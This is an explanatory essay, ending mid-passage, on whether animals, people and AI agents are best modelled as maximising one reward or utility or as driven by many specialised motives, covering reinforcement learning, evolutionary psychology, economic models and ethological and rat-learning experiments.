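# One Reward or Many Motives: How Best to Model What Drives an Agent

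## The question and the ideas it rests on

Motivation is whatever moves an animal, a person or an artificial agent to do one thing rather than another. A gazelle that sees green shoots in a meadow and lions watching the same spot has a reason to approach and a reason to stay away. Evolutionary psychologists and students of animal behaviour usually explain such a case with specialised motives. They treat hunger and fear as separate mechanisms, each with its own triggers, internal variables and rules. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score), neuroeconomics (the study of how brains make choices) and decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) usually describe the gazelle as pursuing a single quantity, which they call reward, value or utility. Whether the two descriptions conflict, as they seem to,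 depends on where in the gazelle, or in its history, one looks for that quantity.

### The master utility function

The gazelle example comes from Geoffrey Miller's *Biomimetic alignment* (2023). Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, asks what AI developers could learn from the way natural selection shaped animal brains. He holds that evolution gave animals many separate evaluation functions, for foraging, mating, avoiding predators, avoiding pathogens and competing with rivals, and that these often conflict. In his view, the relative strengths of the gazelle's hunger and fear usually settle the conflict, rather than a "master utility function" that weighs every relevant input.

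Steven Byrnes, who works on what reward circuitry might make an AI system safe, replied in a comment that he was not sure what distinction Miller was drawing. He gave the example of a person choosing between television and the gym. The choice affects hunger, thirst, body temperature, energy reserves and social life, but the person still does one or the other. Byrnes concluded that some final common pathway must mark a course of action as worth doing or not, all things considered, and must weigh the inputs "in a certain sense". He does not like the term "utility function" for this pathway and usually says "reward", with caveats.

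Byrnes is right that the gazelle takes one action, but that leaves open how its brain selects it. Suppose hunger pulls the gazelle into the meadow with a strength of 5, thirst pulls it the same way with a strength of 4 because a stream runs there, and fear pushes it back with a strength of 7 (the numbers are invented). If the brain adds the pulls, the total toward the meadow is 9 against 7, and the gazelle walks forward. If the strongest motive takes control, the gazelle stays where it is, because fear is strongest. It also stays if the sight of a lion shuts down feeding and drinking, however strong its hunger and thirst are. Each rule produces a single action, but only the adding rule weighs all the inputs in the sense that Miller denies.

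Miller's phrase about relative strengths seems to fit the rule that the strongest motive takes control. But that rule already requires hunger and fear to have strengths that the brain can compare, which is much of what Byrnes was asking for. They still differ on whether weaker motives affect behavior when another motive is stronger, and only evidence about animals can answer that.

Miller and Byrnes also talk past each other because of their terminology. Miller uses "utility function" for at least three things in the same essay: a representation of reproductive success inside the brain, a simple reward function that guides learning, and a central weighing of inputs at the moment of choice. Byrnes's reply is about the third, but he calls it by a word from the theory of learning.

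### Four places for a single objective

The *selection criterion* is what the process that built an agent favoured. For the gazelle, the process is natural selection and the criterion is fitness, meaning success in passing on genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Having a single objective at this level means that hunger, fear and the rest spread because, on average, they led to more copies of the genes that produce them, whether or not the gazelle knows it. Miller accepts a single objective at this level but denies that the brain represents it, partly because cues to fitness are unreliable and because an animal could easily cheat its own measure of fitness.

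A *learning signal* is the quantity that strengthens or weakens behaviour during an agent's lifetime or training. After grazing or a narrow escape, something in the gazelle's brain changes what it will do next time. With one objective, good grass would raise a single number, a fright would lower it, and that number would adjust every habit. With several objectives, the gazelle might learn what to eat from grass and where not to go from frights, each by a separate rule.

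The gazelle at the edge of the meadow may also compute a number for each of its options, such as walking forward, waiting or running, and then take the action with the highest number. Each of these numbers is a *decision-time value*. Byrnes's final common pathway and Miller's contest between hunger and fear both concern decision-time values. A single objective in this sense would mean that the gazelle scores every option on the same scale, so that more grass can make up for more danger.

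An ecologist might watch the animal for a month, find that it tolerates a nearer lion when the grass is richer, and write a formula that predicts its choices from the quality of the grass and the lion's distance. The formula is an *outside description*. In this sense, having one objective means only that one function fits the animal's choices, and a good fit is little evidence of how the animal makes them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, rational agents act as if they maximise expected utility, but they need not do the calculation or even have the concept. The reference page *utility function* adds that more than one such function can fit an agent's observed preferences while the agent represents none of them.

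Miller describes a simulation, published by David Ackley and Michael Littman in 1991, that shows how the levels can differ. Simple creatures with limited vision lived in a virtual world of carnivores, food and obstacles. Each creature had an action network, which turned what it saw into behaviour, and an evaluation network, which turned what it saw into a score used to train the action network. Simulated genes fixed the evaluation network for life and set the starting point of the action network. The world itself provided no reward. In the early generations, most evaluation networks scored the wrong things, so creatures got steadily better at running towards carnivores and into obstacles. It took many generations of selection for the scores to track what kept a creature alive.

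So these creatures had a learning signal that differed from their selection criterion and at first pointed the opposite way. They also show that an agent can learn from a single number without using one to choose its actions. They had no obvious decision-time value. As Miller describes it, the action network went straight from cues to behaviour, without scoring and comparing options.

### Reward, value and utility

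In reinforcement learning, an agent starts in some situation, called a state. It takes an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and arrives in a new state. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

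*Value* is the total an agent can expect from a given point onwards. Reward and value often differ. A dry hillside gives a gazelle little reward, but it has high value if it leads to a rich valley. An agent therefore does better to choose by value, and since nobody hands it the values it has to estimate them. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

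new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose the gazelle's estimate for entering the meadow is 4. It enters, a lion charges, and the gazelle escapes to a place where its best option has an estimate of 5. The fright counts as a reward of −2. With γ at 0.9, the revised value is −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5, which is 1.5 below the original estimate. This difference of −1.5 is the prediction error. The gazelle learns by adding a fraction α of the error to its old estimate, so with α at 0.1 the estimate drops from 4 to 3.85.

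Reward in this theory is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list. The theory does not require a brain to contain one master reward signal, because the number can stand for the combined effect of many signals that mark sensations as good or bad. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, went further and proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one such number over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, remarks that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues work out what conditions a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, as a consequence of these conditions, a reward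 function cannot express goals that cannot be compared with one another or that have no common measure.

A *utility function*, a term from decision theory, assigns numbers to outcomes, whereas reward assigns them to moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A good meal in the meadow might have a utility of 10, death −200, and a poor but safe meal elsewhere 2. If entering the meadow carries a 5 per cent chance of death, its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so the safe meal is better. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected utility rises to 7.9, and entering the meadow is better.

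As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can start from utilities such as these and use them to decide what to prefer, or start from preferences and derive utilities from them. On the second reading, a utility function represents an agent's preferences if, for any two gambles, the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A gazelle that calculates −0.5 and 2 before it moves has a decision-time value. If its behavior merely fits such numbers, they are an observer's description from outside. "The gazelle has a utility function" could mean either, and much of the disagreement over single objectives comes from this ambiguity.

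### Innate, specialised, never summed

Arguments for many motives often combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that motives are innate, meaning that the genome specifies them and experience at most adjusts them. The second is that they are specialised, meaning that each uses particular cues and rules for a particular kind of problem. The third is that arbitration, the process that decides which of several competing motives controls behaviour, never sums them.

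None of the three implies another. An urge to earn money has its own cues and rules, but drive theory treats it as a product of conditioning, as *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* recounts. A general restlessness that any bodily need could trigger would be innate but not specialised. And a person can learn a rule that they don't weigh against anything else, such as never selling the family farm at any price.

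Byrnes accepts that motives are innate and specialised but rejects the claim that they are never summed. He thinks that a region of the mouse midbrain innately detects dark shapes expanding overhead, as a diving bird would look, and triggers a dash for cover. He guesses, with low confidence, that a fair description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of code. He still expects all this machinery to converge on one final pathway, so evidence for inborn, specialised detectors doesn't settle his dispute with Miller. Neither does Miller's remark that, if master utility functions worked well, animals might have evolved near-blank brains with a few crude rewards. That remark counts against a *simple* inborn reward function, but not against a complicated one that ends in a sum.

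### From instincts to reward learning

Psychologists argued over much of this a century ago in different terms. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), used "instinct" in its usual sense of acting towards certain ends without foreseeing them and without having learned how. He thought that some animals seem to hesitate and choose only because their many instincts "block each other's path". William McDougall thought he was only making a common view more precise, but admitted in a chapter he later added to *An Introduction to Social Psychology* that the book had helped bring a controversy to a head. By 1924 Luther Bernard was complaining in *Instinct* that hardly any concept in the social sciences had such varied uses and so uncertain a meaning. Clark Hull instead proposed a mechanism based on drives. A drive is a push to act that grows as a bodily variable moves away from its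 set point, and whatever behaviour reduces the drive becomes more likely. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, call this theory the dominant account of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull allowed many sources of drive, but his formula, which *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* sets out, already combined them into a single number that multiplies the strength of a habit. The theory had trouble explaining why hungry rats endured electric shocks to explore a new place and why monkeys worked at puzzles for no reward, as *On what motivates us* describes. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, relates how incentives, the pull of rewards to come, largely replaced drives. Then Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate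 of Prediction and Reward*, described neurons in the primate brain that release the chemical dopamine and whose activity apparently signals errors in predicting rewarding events, the same sort of quantity as the gazelle's −1.5.

### The main positions

Miller and many other evolutionary psychologists hold that animals have many specialised motives and no central function that adds them up. Defenders of a common currency, many of them neuroeconomists, hold that the brain has to place its options on one scale before it can choose, however many motives there are. A third view, between these two, is that many built-in needs feed one learning signal. Keramati and Gutkin state this view mathematically, and in Byrnes's version, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, a steering part of the brain teaches a learning part. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton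 claimed in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities, and that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies directly to them, arguing against combining every objective into that number. Many decision theorists make a weaker claim than any of these, that an agent whose preferences are orderly enough behaves as if it maximised expected utility, whatever goes on inside it.

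## The evolutionary argument for many specialised motives

The best-known argument for many specialised motives comes from the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who began to publish it in 1987. They argue that no animal has the simplest kind of brain one might expect natural selection to build, which would estimate how each possible action affects the animal's fitness and choose the best one. They give three reasons. First, what counts as success in feeding differs from what counts as success in choosing a mate. Second, an animal can rarely observe, within its own lifetime, how its actions affect its fitness. Third, a learner that starts with no built-in content has far more possible actions than it could ever try.

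### Fitness maximisers and adaptation executors

Some biologists have described animals as striving for fitness. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the varied social systems within a species might all follow from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, reply that this confuses two kinds of feedback process. Selection works on genes over generations, while feedback processes in some brains steer behaviour towards a state that the brain represents, such as a full stomach. Because the two look alike, people can easily assume that an animal pursues the "goal" of evolution the way it pursues a full stomach.

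Evolutionary psychologists call their alternative an *adaptation executor*, an animal that runs the programs that helped its ancestors reproduce. If its surroundings change, it may go on doing what used to work, while a fitness maximiser would switch to whatever works now. Human birth rates fit the adaptation executor better. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) points out that fertility fell when incomes rose in modern times. People who wanted above all to leave descendants would have spent the extra money on children.

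A more popular but weaker example holds that people overeat because sugar and fat were once scarce, so our ancestors never evolved a limit on their appetite for them. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, reject this account because people do have mechanisms that regulate how much sugar they eat, and because obesity in the West mainly affects the poor, while those who can afford any food they like are more often slim. They prefer an account in which appetite responds to how plentiful and predictable food is. An adaptation executor can therefore be flexible, as long as its flexibility follows rules that selection shaped.

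### Different standards of success

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that two problems need separate motives when the brain cannot derive its standards for both from the same inborn core. They illustrate the problem with an imagined program that chooses foods for their kindness, or friends for their flavour and calories. Feeding and sex need separate motives because no single set of criteria picks out both good meals and good mates. Walking needs no motive of its own, because people walk to get other things they value. The brain needs only a way to compute effort, since the same person will walk 10 feet for a reward but not 10 miles. By this test, they count distinct motives for food, sex, parenting, disease, predators, friendship and scores of other matters.

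Fitness is the one obvious candidate for a common core. Good meals and good mates both lead to more descendants, and an animal that could see this would need no other standard. So the argument from different standards works only if animals cannot see how their actions affect fitness.

The philosopher David Buller makes another objection in *Evolutionary Psychology*. He thinks Cosmides and Tooby mistake differences in behaviour for differences in mechanism. The same computer program can produce spreadsheets and bar charts, and the same way of learning might produce good choices of food and of mates. His example is a girl who learns by imitation. She watches her parents pick plump, juicy peaches and does the same. When she later needs a mate, she copies how other women choose men instead of applying her standards for peaches, so one general mechanism has given her two sets of standards.

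Buller does not claim that people learn this way, and Tooby and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they could. The girl can see whom her aunt married but not the alternatives her aunt rejected, so she cannot work out what her aunt values. Her interests also conflict with those of the people around her, and selection would soon remove anyone who simply adopted other people's values. Children refuse foods their parents urge on them, and adolescents in strict religious schools often ignore what their teachers say about sex.

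They add a more general argument, based on David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The senses do not detect value. A baby is something to care for to its mother, a meal to a predator and a home to a parasite, because their brains differ. Similarly, the same man is one woman's husband and another woman's father. A brain could not learn from observation alone which of these responses is right unless it already valued something, and even an imitator must care about being like the people she imitates. Buller's example does show that different standards need not imply different mechanisms, but it does not remove the need for some inborn values.

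Tooby and colleagues say that the real debate is about how many motives are inborn. Hume's point alone would allow just one, such as a liking for social approval from which a child learned everything else.

### Consequences that an animal cannot observe

Incest is the clearest case of an action whose effects on fitness are hard to see. Close relatives often carry the same harmful recessive genes, which harm a child who inherits a copy from each parent. To learn this from experience, a fitness maximiser would have to produce children with both relatives and strangers and compare them. If 10 per cent of its children with strangers died young and 20 per cent of its children with relatives did (the figures are invented), it would need about 200 children of each kind to detect the difference reliably. By then it would have suffered the losses it was trying to learn to avoid. Many invertebrates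 could not make the comparison at all because, as Miller notes, they die before they see their offspring.

Natural selection can produce an aversion to incest without any animal noticing that inbreeding harms offspring. If a gene makes siblings sexually unattractive to each other, its carriers have healthier descendants, and the gene spreads over many generations. The aversion has to be triggered by a cue that usually indicates a sibling. According to Nettle and Scott-Phillips, there is considerable evidence that people across cultures tend not to feel attracted to those they grew up with, or to those who grew up with the same mother.

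Unrelated children who grow up together, as in an Israeli kibbutz, offer a way to test whether aversion to incest is a specialised motive or a taught taboo. Elders could teach such a taboo because societies notice harm from inbreeding that individuals miss. If a shared childhood triggers the aversion, these children should feel it towards each other, even though a match between them would not harm their descendants. A taboo cannot explain the aversion where no rule forbids such matches, and a fitness maximiser that knew the facts would not feel it.

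The argument is weaker for food, because an animal that eats a bad berry may be sick within hours and can learn from that. But nausea is itself a stand-in for fitness. Animals can't use fitness as their learning signal, so selection has to supply quicker ones. The incest case doesn't show how many such stand-ins there are, or whether the brain combines them into one number before it learns.

### Too many possible actions

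If an animal can do ten things at each moment, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty actions. A learner that tried them at random would starve long before it found a good one. Cosmides and Tooby call this growth in possibilities a combinatorial explosion. In their view, natural selection deals with it by building in content, so that a hungry animal attends to food and ignores nearly everything else.

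The psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that a blank slate would fail for this reason, but deny that the solutions therefore have to be specialised. A hungry child knows it has solved its problem when the hunger ends. It can use any method that works, such as crying for a parent, copying a sibling, stumbling on something new or making a plan. Chiappe and MacDonald think that people have many inborn motives, including ones for status, safety, love and a sense of accomplishment, and that they use general intelligence to pursue them all.

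Proponents of a general problem-solving ability cite research on human intelligence and learning, as well as animals that solve problems their ancestors never faced. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens suddenly worked out that they could pull up a length of string with the beak, hold it down with a foot and pull again. Field observers have seen house sparrows trigger the sensors of automatic doors at a bus station, and crows use cars to crack palm nuts. Natural selection cannot have prepared sparrows for automatic doors, but it could have made them want food and given them a broad ability to find ways to get it.

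A general ability to solve problems is compatible with a long list of separate motives. But some motives may work without setting a goal. Tooby and colleagues think a person probably backs away from a snake because being near it feels worse the closer it is. They doubt that the person pictures a bite and plans how to prevent it.

Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, find another gap in the argument from combinatorial explosion. They distinguish the mechanism that processes information from the information it uses. A general reasoner with access to everything it knows has to decide which facts matter before it can act. It could use rules to pick out the relevant facts, but then it would need to decide which rules were relevant, and so on. Limiting each mechanism to a small body of information would solve this problem for a specialised mechanism, but it would work equally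 well for a general one that could access only facts about food.

Wheeler and Atkinson give the example of Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms. Its designers gave it knowledge of its small world of rooms and blocks, and it planned its moves with general rules of logic. It coped, so a general mechanism with specialised knowledge can work. Wheeler and Atkinson add that a design must also beat its rivals to survive natural selection, and they read the evidence from AI as showing that general mechanisms would lose. That evidence is weaker now, because large networks with few built-in specialisms do well across many tasks. However, these networks usually train on far more data than an animal meets in its life, so they do not show that selection would have favoured such a design in animals.

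### How finely selection divided the mind

Cosmides and Tooby usually assume one set of mechanisms for each problem that biologists distinguish, such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats. Nettle and Scott-Phillips call this a gambit that could turn out to be wrong. Biologists found it useful to divide the problem of leaving descendants into smaller problems and write a theory for each, but selection need not have divided the brain the same way. Avoiding predators and finding a mate can be described as two problems or as two parts of the single problem of maximising fitness, and we cannot tell from the facts of evolution which description matches the brain. If the evidence pointed to a few broad mechanisms, such as a general ability to learn associations, those would be products of evolution too. Nettle and Scott-Phillips do not endorse that view, and they doubt that such mechanisms could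 do everything minds do without further constraints.

Buller thinks selection built even less. The developing brain grows many more cells and connections than it keeps, and sensory experience largely determines which ones survive. In his view, experience therefore produces the specialised circuits of an adult brain, as past infections produce particular antibodies, and selection built the brain's ability to form those circuits. The inborn content is a fairly small number of biases. Newborns, for example, prefer to look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and show no preference for real faces over the blobs. Circuits specialised for faces develop over years of looking at them.

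Tooby and colleagues also expect inborn content to be sparse. They suggest that selection would build in only the simplest cue needed to direct a motive at its object, and experience would fill in the detail. By "innate" they mean that a trait develops reliably in the species' normal surroundings, even if experience plays a large part. This is close to Buller's three blobs. The two sides still disagree about how many such starting points there are and whether selection shaped the finished circuits as well as the first biases. Buller's case is strongest for perception. A brain can learn what faces are like by looking at them, but looking can't teach it to find one face attractive and a brother's face off-putting.

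This dispute looks larger than it is because the two sides use the word "module" differently. Critics often take it to mean a sealed unit that no outside information can enter. Tooby and colleagues use it for any evolved specialisation, sealed or not, and they accept that some general processes exist too. Hunger and fear can therefore be modules in their sense and still exchange information before the gazelle moves.

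### Miller's five reasons

Miller asks why animals did not evolve brains that pursue fitness directly. He rejects the common answer that brains lack the computing power, since a honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. He gives five other reasons, which he presents as a hypothesis:

- **Poor cues.** Whatever an animal can sense at the moment of choice says too little about its future fitness to guide learning.
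- **Slow learning.** A brain would take too long to learn what promotes fitness. A young animal has to flee from the first hawk it meets.
- **Fragility.** Mutations and random events in the environment would easily upset the estimate of fitness.
- **Manipulation.** Other animals could exploit the estimate for their own benefit.
- **Hacking of its own reward.** The animal could find ways to raise its estimate without doing anything useful.

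The first two reasons restate the problem that incest illustrates. The third is plausible if all behaviour depends on one estimate, because an error in that estimate would distort every decision, while a fault in the fear of snakes might not affect feeding.

Manipulation and hacking are less clearly reasons to have many motives, because they affect specialised motives too. Miller mentions males that court females with fake gifts of food, which exploit a specific appetite. His example of hacking also involves a specialised rule. He imagines a male with a rule to ejaculate as often as possible near females of his species, which he could satisfy by masturbating. Separate motives may limit the damage, though, since a female that falls for a fake gift can still run from a predator.

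All five reasons count against a brain that represents fitness and tries to maximise it, but not against one that has separate mechanisms for hunger, fear and lust and adds up their outputs when it chooses. The second kind of brain would have a single decision-time value without representing its fitness.

### Food and sex inside one utility function

Economists have modelled mathematically how selection might produce such an agent. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, begin by asking, as Cosmides and Tooby do, why people care about anything besides descendants if descendants are all that counts in evolution.

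In their model, an agent gets one chance to eat. If it eats, it survives long enough to reproduce with probability p. If it refuses, the probability is q. The agent doesn't know p or q, but it has signs of each, such as a rival near the food or a recent drought, and it turns both kinds of sign into estimates by the same rule. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1 and failing to do so has a utility of 0. Eating has a utility of its own, y, whatever happens afterwards. The agent maximises expected utility, so it eats when

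y + its estimate of p > its estimate of q.

Selection favours agents that eat when p really is greater than q. If the agent always drew the right conclusions from the signs, the best value of y would be zero. The agent would take no pleasure in food and would eat only because it understood that eating helps it survive and reproduce.

Now suppose the agent underestimates how often famine strikes. Using invented numbers, its true chance of success is 0.80 if it eats today and 0.75 if it refuses, but it estimates the chance after refusing at 0.83. With y at zero, it compares 0.80 with 0.83 and wrongly refuses. With y at 0.05, it compares 0.85 with 0.83 and eats. The next day a lion lies near the food, and the agent correctly estimates its chance at 0.50 if it eats. With y still at 0.05, the total for eating is 0.55, so it stays away. If y were 0.40, the total would be 0.90 and the agent would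 walk up to the lion. A moderate liking for food corrects the agent's mistake about famine and still lets it use what it knows about lions.

The best value of y has an exact condition. A small increase in y changes the choice only of agents that are on the point of eating, which are those whose estimate of p − q equals −y. If eating would on average help those agents, a stronger liking for food spreads, and if it would harm them, a weaker one spreads. Selection therefore settles where

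the average of p − q, among agents whose estimate of p − q is −y, equals 0.

The pleasure of eating therefore makes up for whatever the agent fails to understand in close decisions, rather than measuring the average benefit of food. For the same reason, selection need not attach any pleasure to courtship if the agent already enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

Selection can change an agent's tastes more easily than it can improve the agent's beliefs. A mutation can easily make carrots taste a little better, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A would require many coordinated changes to the brain. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that a fairly complete account of basic grammar fills a couple of dozen pages, while what we know of nutrition would fill thousands. They also show that if the agent has to use one rule for all its estimates, y remains useful even when that rule is the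 best possible.

Rayo and Robson reach a similar result by a different route. They imagine that Nature has learned over millions of years that food is good, while the individual knows where the food is today. Nature cannot pass on its knowledge as beliefs, but it can shape what the individual wants. Under certain conditions on how actions affect fitness, they prove that the individual makes the best choice possible with both kinds of information if its utility has the form

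U = offspring + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

where each added term depends on one kind of action, such as how much the individual eats. They also prove that offspring alone will generally not do.

These agents value for their own sake food, sex and whatever else selection has added. Yet each has a single utility function and compares all its options on one scale. The models assume, much as Cosmides and Tooby do, that individuals don't know enough to pursue fitness well and can't learn enough in time. Selection should therefore produce agents that value many things, whether or not their brains add those values together.

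An agent can feel torn between two motives even if it weighs them on a common scale. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak that is ready to eat with one that the agent would have to hunt for. Hunting conditions change quickly, and the agent can see the changes, so it should trust its own judgement about whether to hunt. Famines are rare and hard to foresee, so when a steak is in front of it, the agent should lean towards eating, even if it thinks food is plentiful. Selection can produce both behaviours by giving the agent a moderate pleasure in eating and a penalty for leaving an available steak uneaten. Because of that penalty, a diner who resists the steak wishes he had never entered the restaurant. This feels like a struggle between appetite and restraint, but the diner in the model maximises a single function that depends on whether a steak is available. Robson and Samuelson (2011) go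 further in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, arguing that selection may separate the utility that guides a choice from the utility that the person feels afterwards.

The economists' models show only that the evolutionary argument does not rule out a single utility function. They are not evidence that real brains use one, because the economists assume it from the start.

Tooby and colleagues accept a common scale. They write that a "unidimensional neural currency must exist", because an animal that can do only one thing at a time has to rank its options by their likely payoff. A mother normally keeps away from a python, but she will move closer to pull her child from its coils, so the system that handles snakes must produce a value that her brain can compare with the child's life. They consider this currency a small part of motivation, and complain that economists and learning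 theorists mistake it for the whole. Miller goes further and denies that animals weigh all the relevant inputs. To support this, he would need evidence about how separate motives combine. According to Nettle and Scott-Phillips, evolutionary psychologists in this tradition have studied that question less thoroughly than the motives themselves.

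## How specialised motives work in animals and people

Researchers know more about how single motives work than about how they combine. The oldest detailed evidence comes from ethology, a branch of zoology that Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen made famous in the 1930s. Ethologists looked for the exact features of a situation that set off a particular act, often by offering animals crude fakes and watching which ones produced the act.

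### Acts that a cue sets off

Lorenz and Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) describes their standard example. According to Intropsych's *Konrad Lorenz*, a greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest first looks away, looks back and moves her head towards it a few times. Then she stretches her neck out fully and waddles over, low to the ground. When the underside of her beak touches the egg, she slowly draws her neck in and rolls the egg home, moving her beak from side to side to keep it from rolling off course. A biology textbook from Macmillan classes this as a fixed action pattern, a sequence that an animal completes once something has triggered it.

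A gigantic egg can serve as the trigger in place of a goose egg, according to Psych Web's *Summary* of classic ethology. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reported that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will sit on rounded objects within very wide limits of size and colour. He used the term *sign stimuli* for the few features that an inborn response depends on. Some fakes work better than real eggs. According to The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*, Tinbergen found that birds with small, pale, grey-flecked eggs preferred to incubate huge plaster ones painted vivid blue with black spots.

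Sitting on an egg helps spread a bird's genes only if the egg hatches, and a plaster egg can't. A bird that chose between eggs by their consequences would pick its own, but these birds chose by size, colour and markings, which are good enough guides in a natural nest.

The brain of a bird that prefers giant eggs probably measures how strongly each object shows the relevant features. If the bird only checked whether an object counted as an egg, it would have no reason to prefer the bigger one. So even this very specialised motive seems to compare options by amount, although it applies only to eggs.

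In spring the male three-spined stickleback, Tinbergen's favourite animal, turns red on the throat and belly, defends a territory and builds a nest. Tinbergen and his co-workers put models of sticklebacks into more than 20 territories. The males attacked crude models with red undersides much more intensely than realistic models without red. When the researchers replaced a territory's owner with a model, a red model slowed the neighbour's invasion, but a model without red made hardly any difference. Females followed only red models.

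Posture also affects how a male stickleback reacts to other sticklebacks. A stickleback threatens with its head down, and a female ready to spawn holds her head up. Experimenters could get a male either to fight a model fish or to lead it to his nest, depending on how they tilted it. A male that had grown up alone and had never seen another stickleback reacted to these cues as other males did. Tinbergen concluded that each inborn reaction depends on its own sign stimuli. He described the differences in reaction mostly in words, without counts, so their size is hard to judge.

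Experience can change one inborn reaction without changing another. Tinbergen cites work by Seitz, who raised a male cichlid fish in isolation. The fish fought the same dummies as normal males. But it also courted very simple dummies, such as a silvery ball, while normal males never courted any dummy. Experience had apparently narrowed what normal males court but not what they fight.

None of these experiments tests how motives compete. The goose retrieves an egg with a fixed routine, but she hesitates before she starts, and the routine doesn't explain how her brain weighs egg-rolling against feeding or watching for a fox.

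### What rats learn from illness and from pain

Many psychologists of the time would have disregarded such cases, because they thought learning followed the same laws in every animal and every task. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls this view general-process learning theory. According to this theory, reinforcers, the events that make earlier behaviour more or less likely, are interchangeable, so any reward should strengthen any act it follows, and any punishment should turn an animal against any cue that came before it. In the learning rule for the gazelle, a fright worth −2 and a stomach ache worth −2 would have the same effect.

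John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this idea on rats in 1966. The rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some rats ill, with lithium or X-rays, and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested each rat with the taste alone and with the light and noise alone. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

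This crossover, in which the better cue changes with the punishment, makes the experiment strong because two simpler explanations don't predict it. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste. If illness were just a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided everything more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals still rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and again shock made the rats avoid the size and illness made them avoid the taste.

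Domjan points out that both experiments lacked control groups. A shock might make a rat nervous of any light or noise for a while, and nausea might make it wary of any taste, even if the rat hasn't learned to connect the two. He and Van Miller found that such effects exist but fade fast. Rats reacted more strongly to unfamiliar lights and noises right after a shock, but not when the shock came five minutes earlier.

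To rule these effects out, Miller and Domjan ran an experiment with six groups of rats in 1981. On the first day, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste. The rat then received a lithium injection, a shock or a harmless saltwater injection. The next day, the rats that had received lithium or a shock swapped treatments, so by the final test all the trained rats had received both punishments and differed only in which one had followed the cue. Rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it, and the taste if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

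Domjan's laboratory also tested whether rats learn this bias from experience, since an adult rat has had many chances to notice that stomach trouble follows food. The researchers used one-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears were still closed, and replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. The pups showed the same pattern. This is very strong evidence that the specialisation is inborn, though Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen published studies have used the full design with two cues and two punishments.

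Another of Miller's experiments shows that the rats learned more than that a cue was bad. He delivered the sweet taste directly into the rats' mouths and played a noise regardless of what they did. Rats that had learned from shock froze when they heard the noise. Rats that had learned from illness gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads when they tasted the sweetness. If each punishment had only lowered a number attached to a cue, the reactions would have had no reason to differ in kind.

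### Trained animals that drifted back

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, ran a business training animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly by rewarding them with food. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes where this training went wrong.

The Brelands taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. At first a pig would run back and forth eagerly. Over some weeks, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and root at it again. In the end a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat in a day. The Brelands suspected that the pig was not hungry enough, so they made it hungrier,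 but the rooting got worse.

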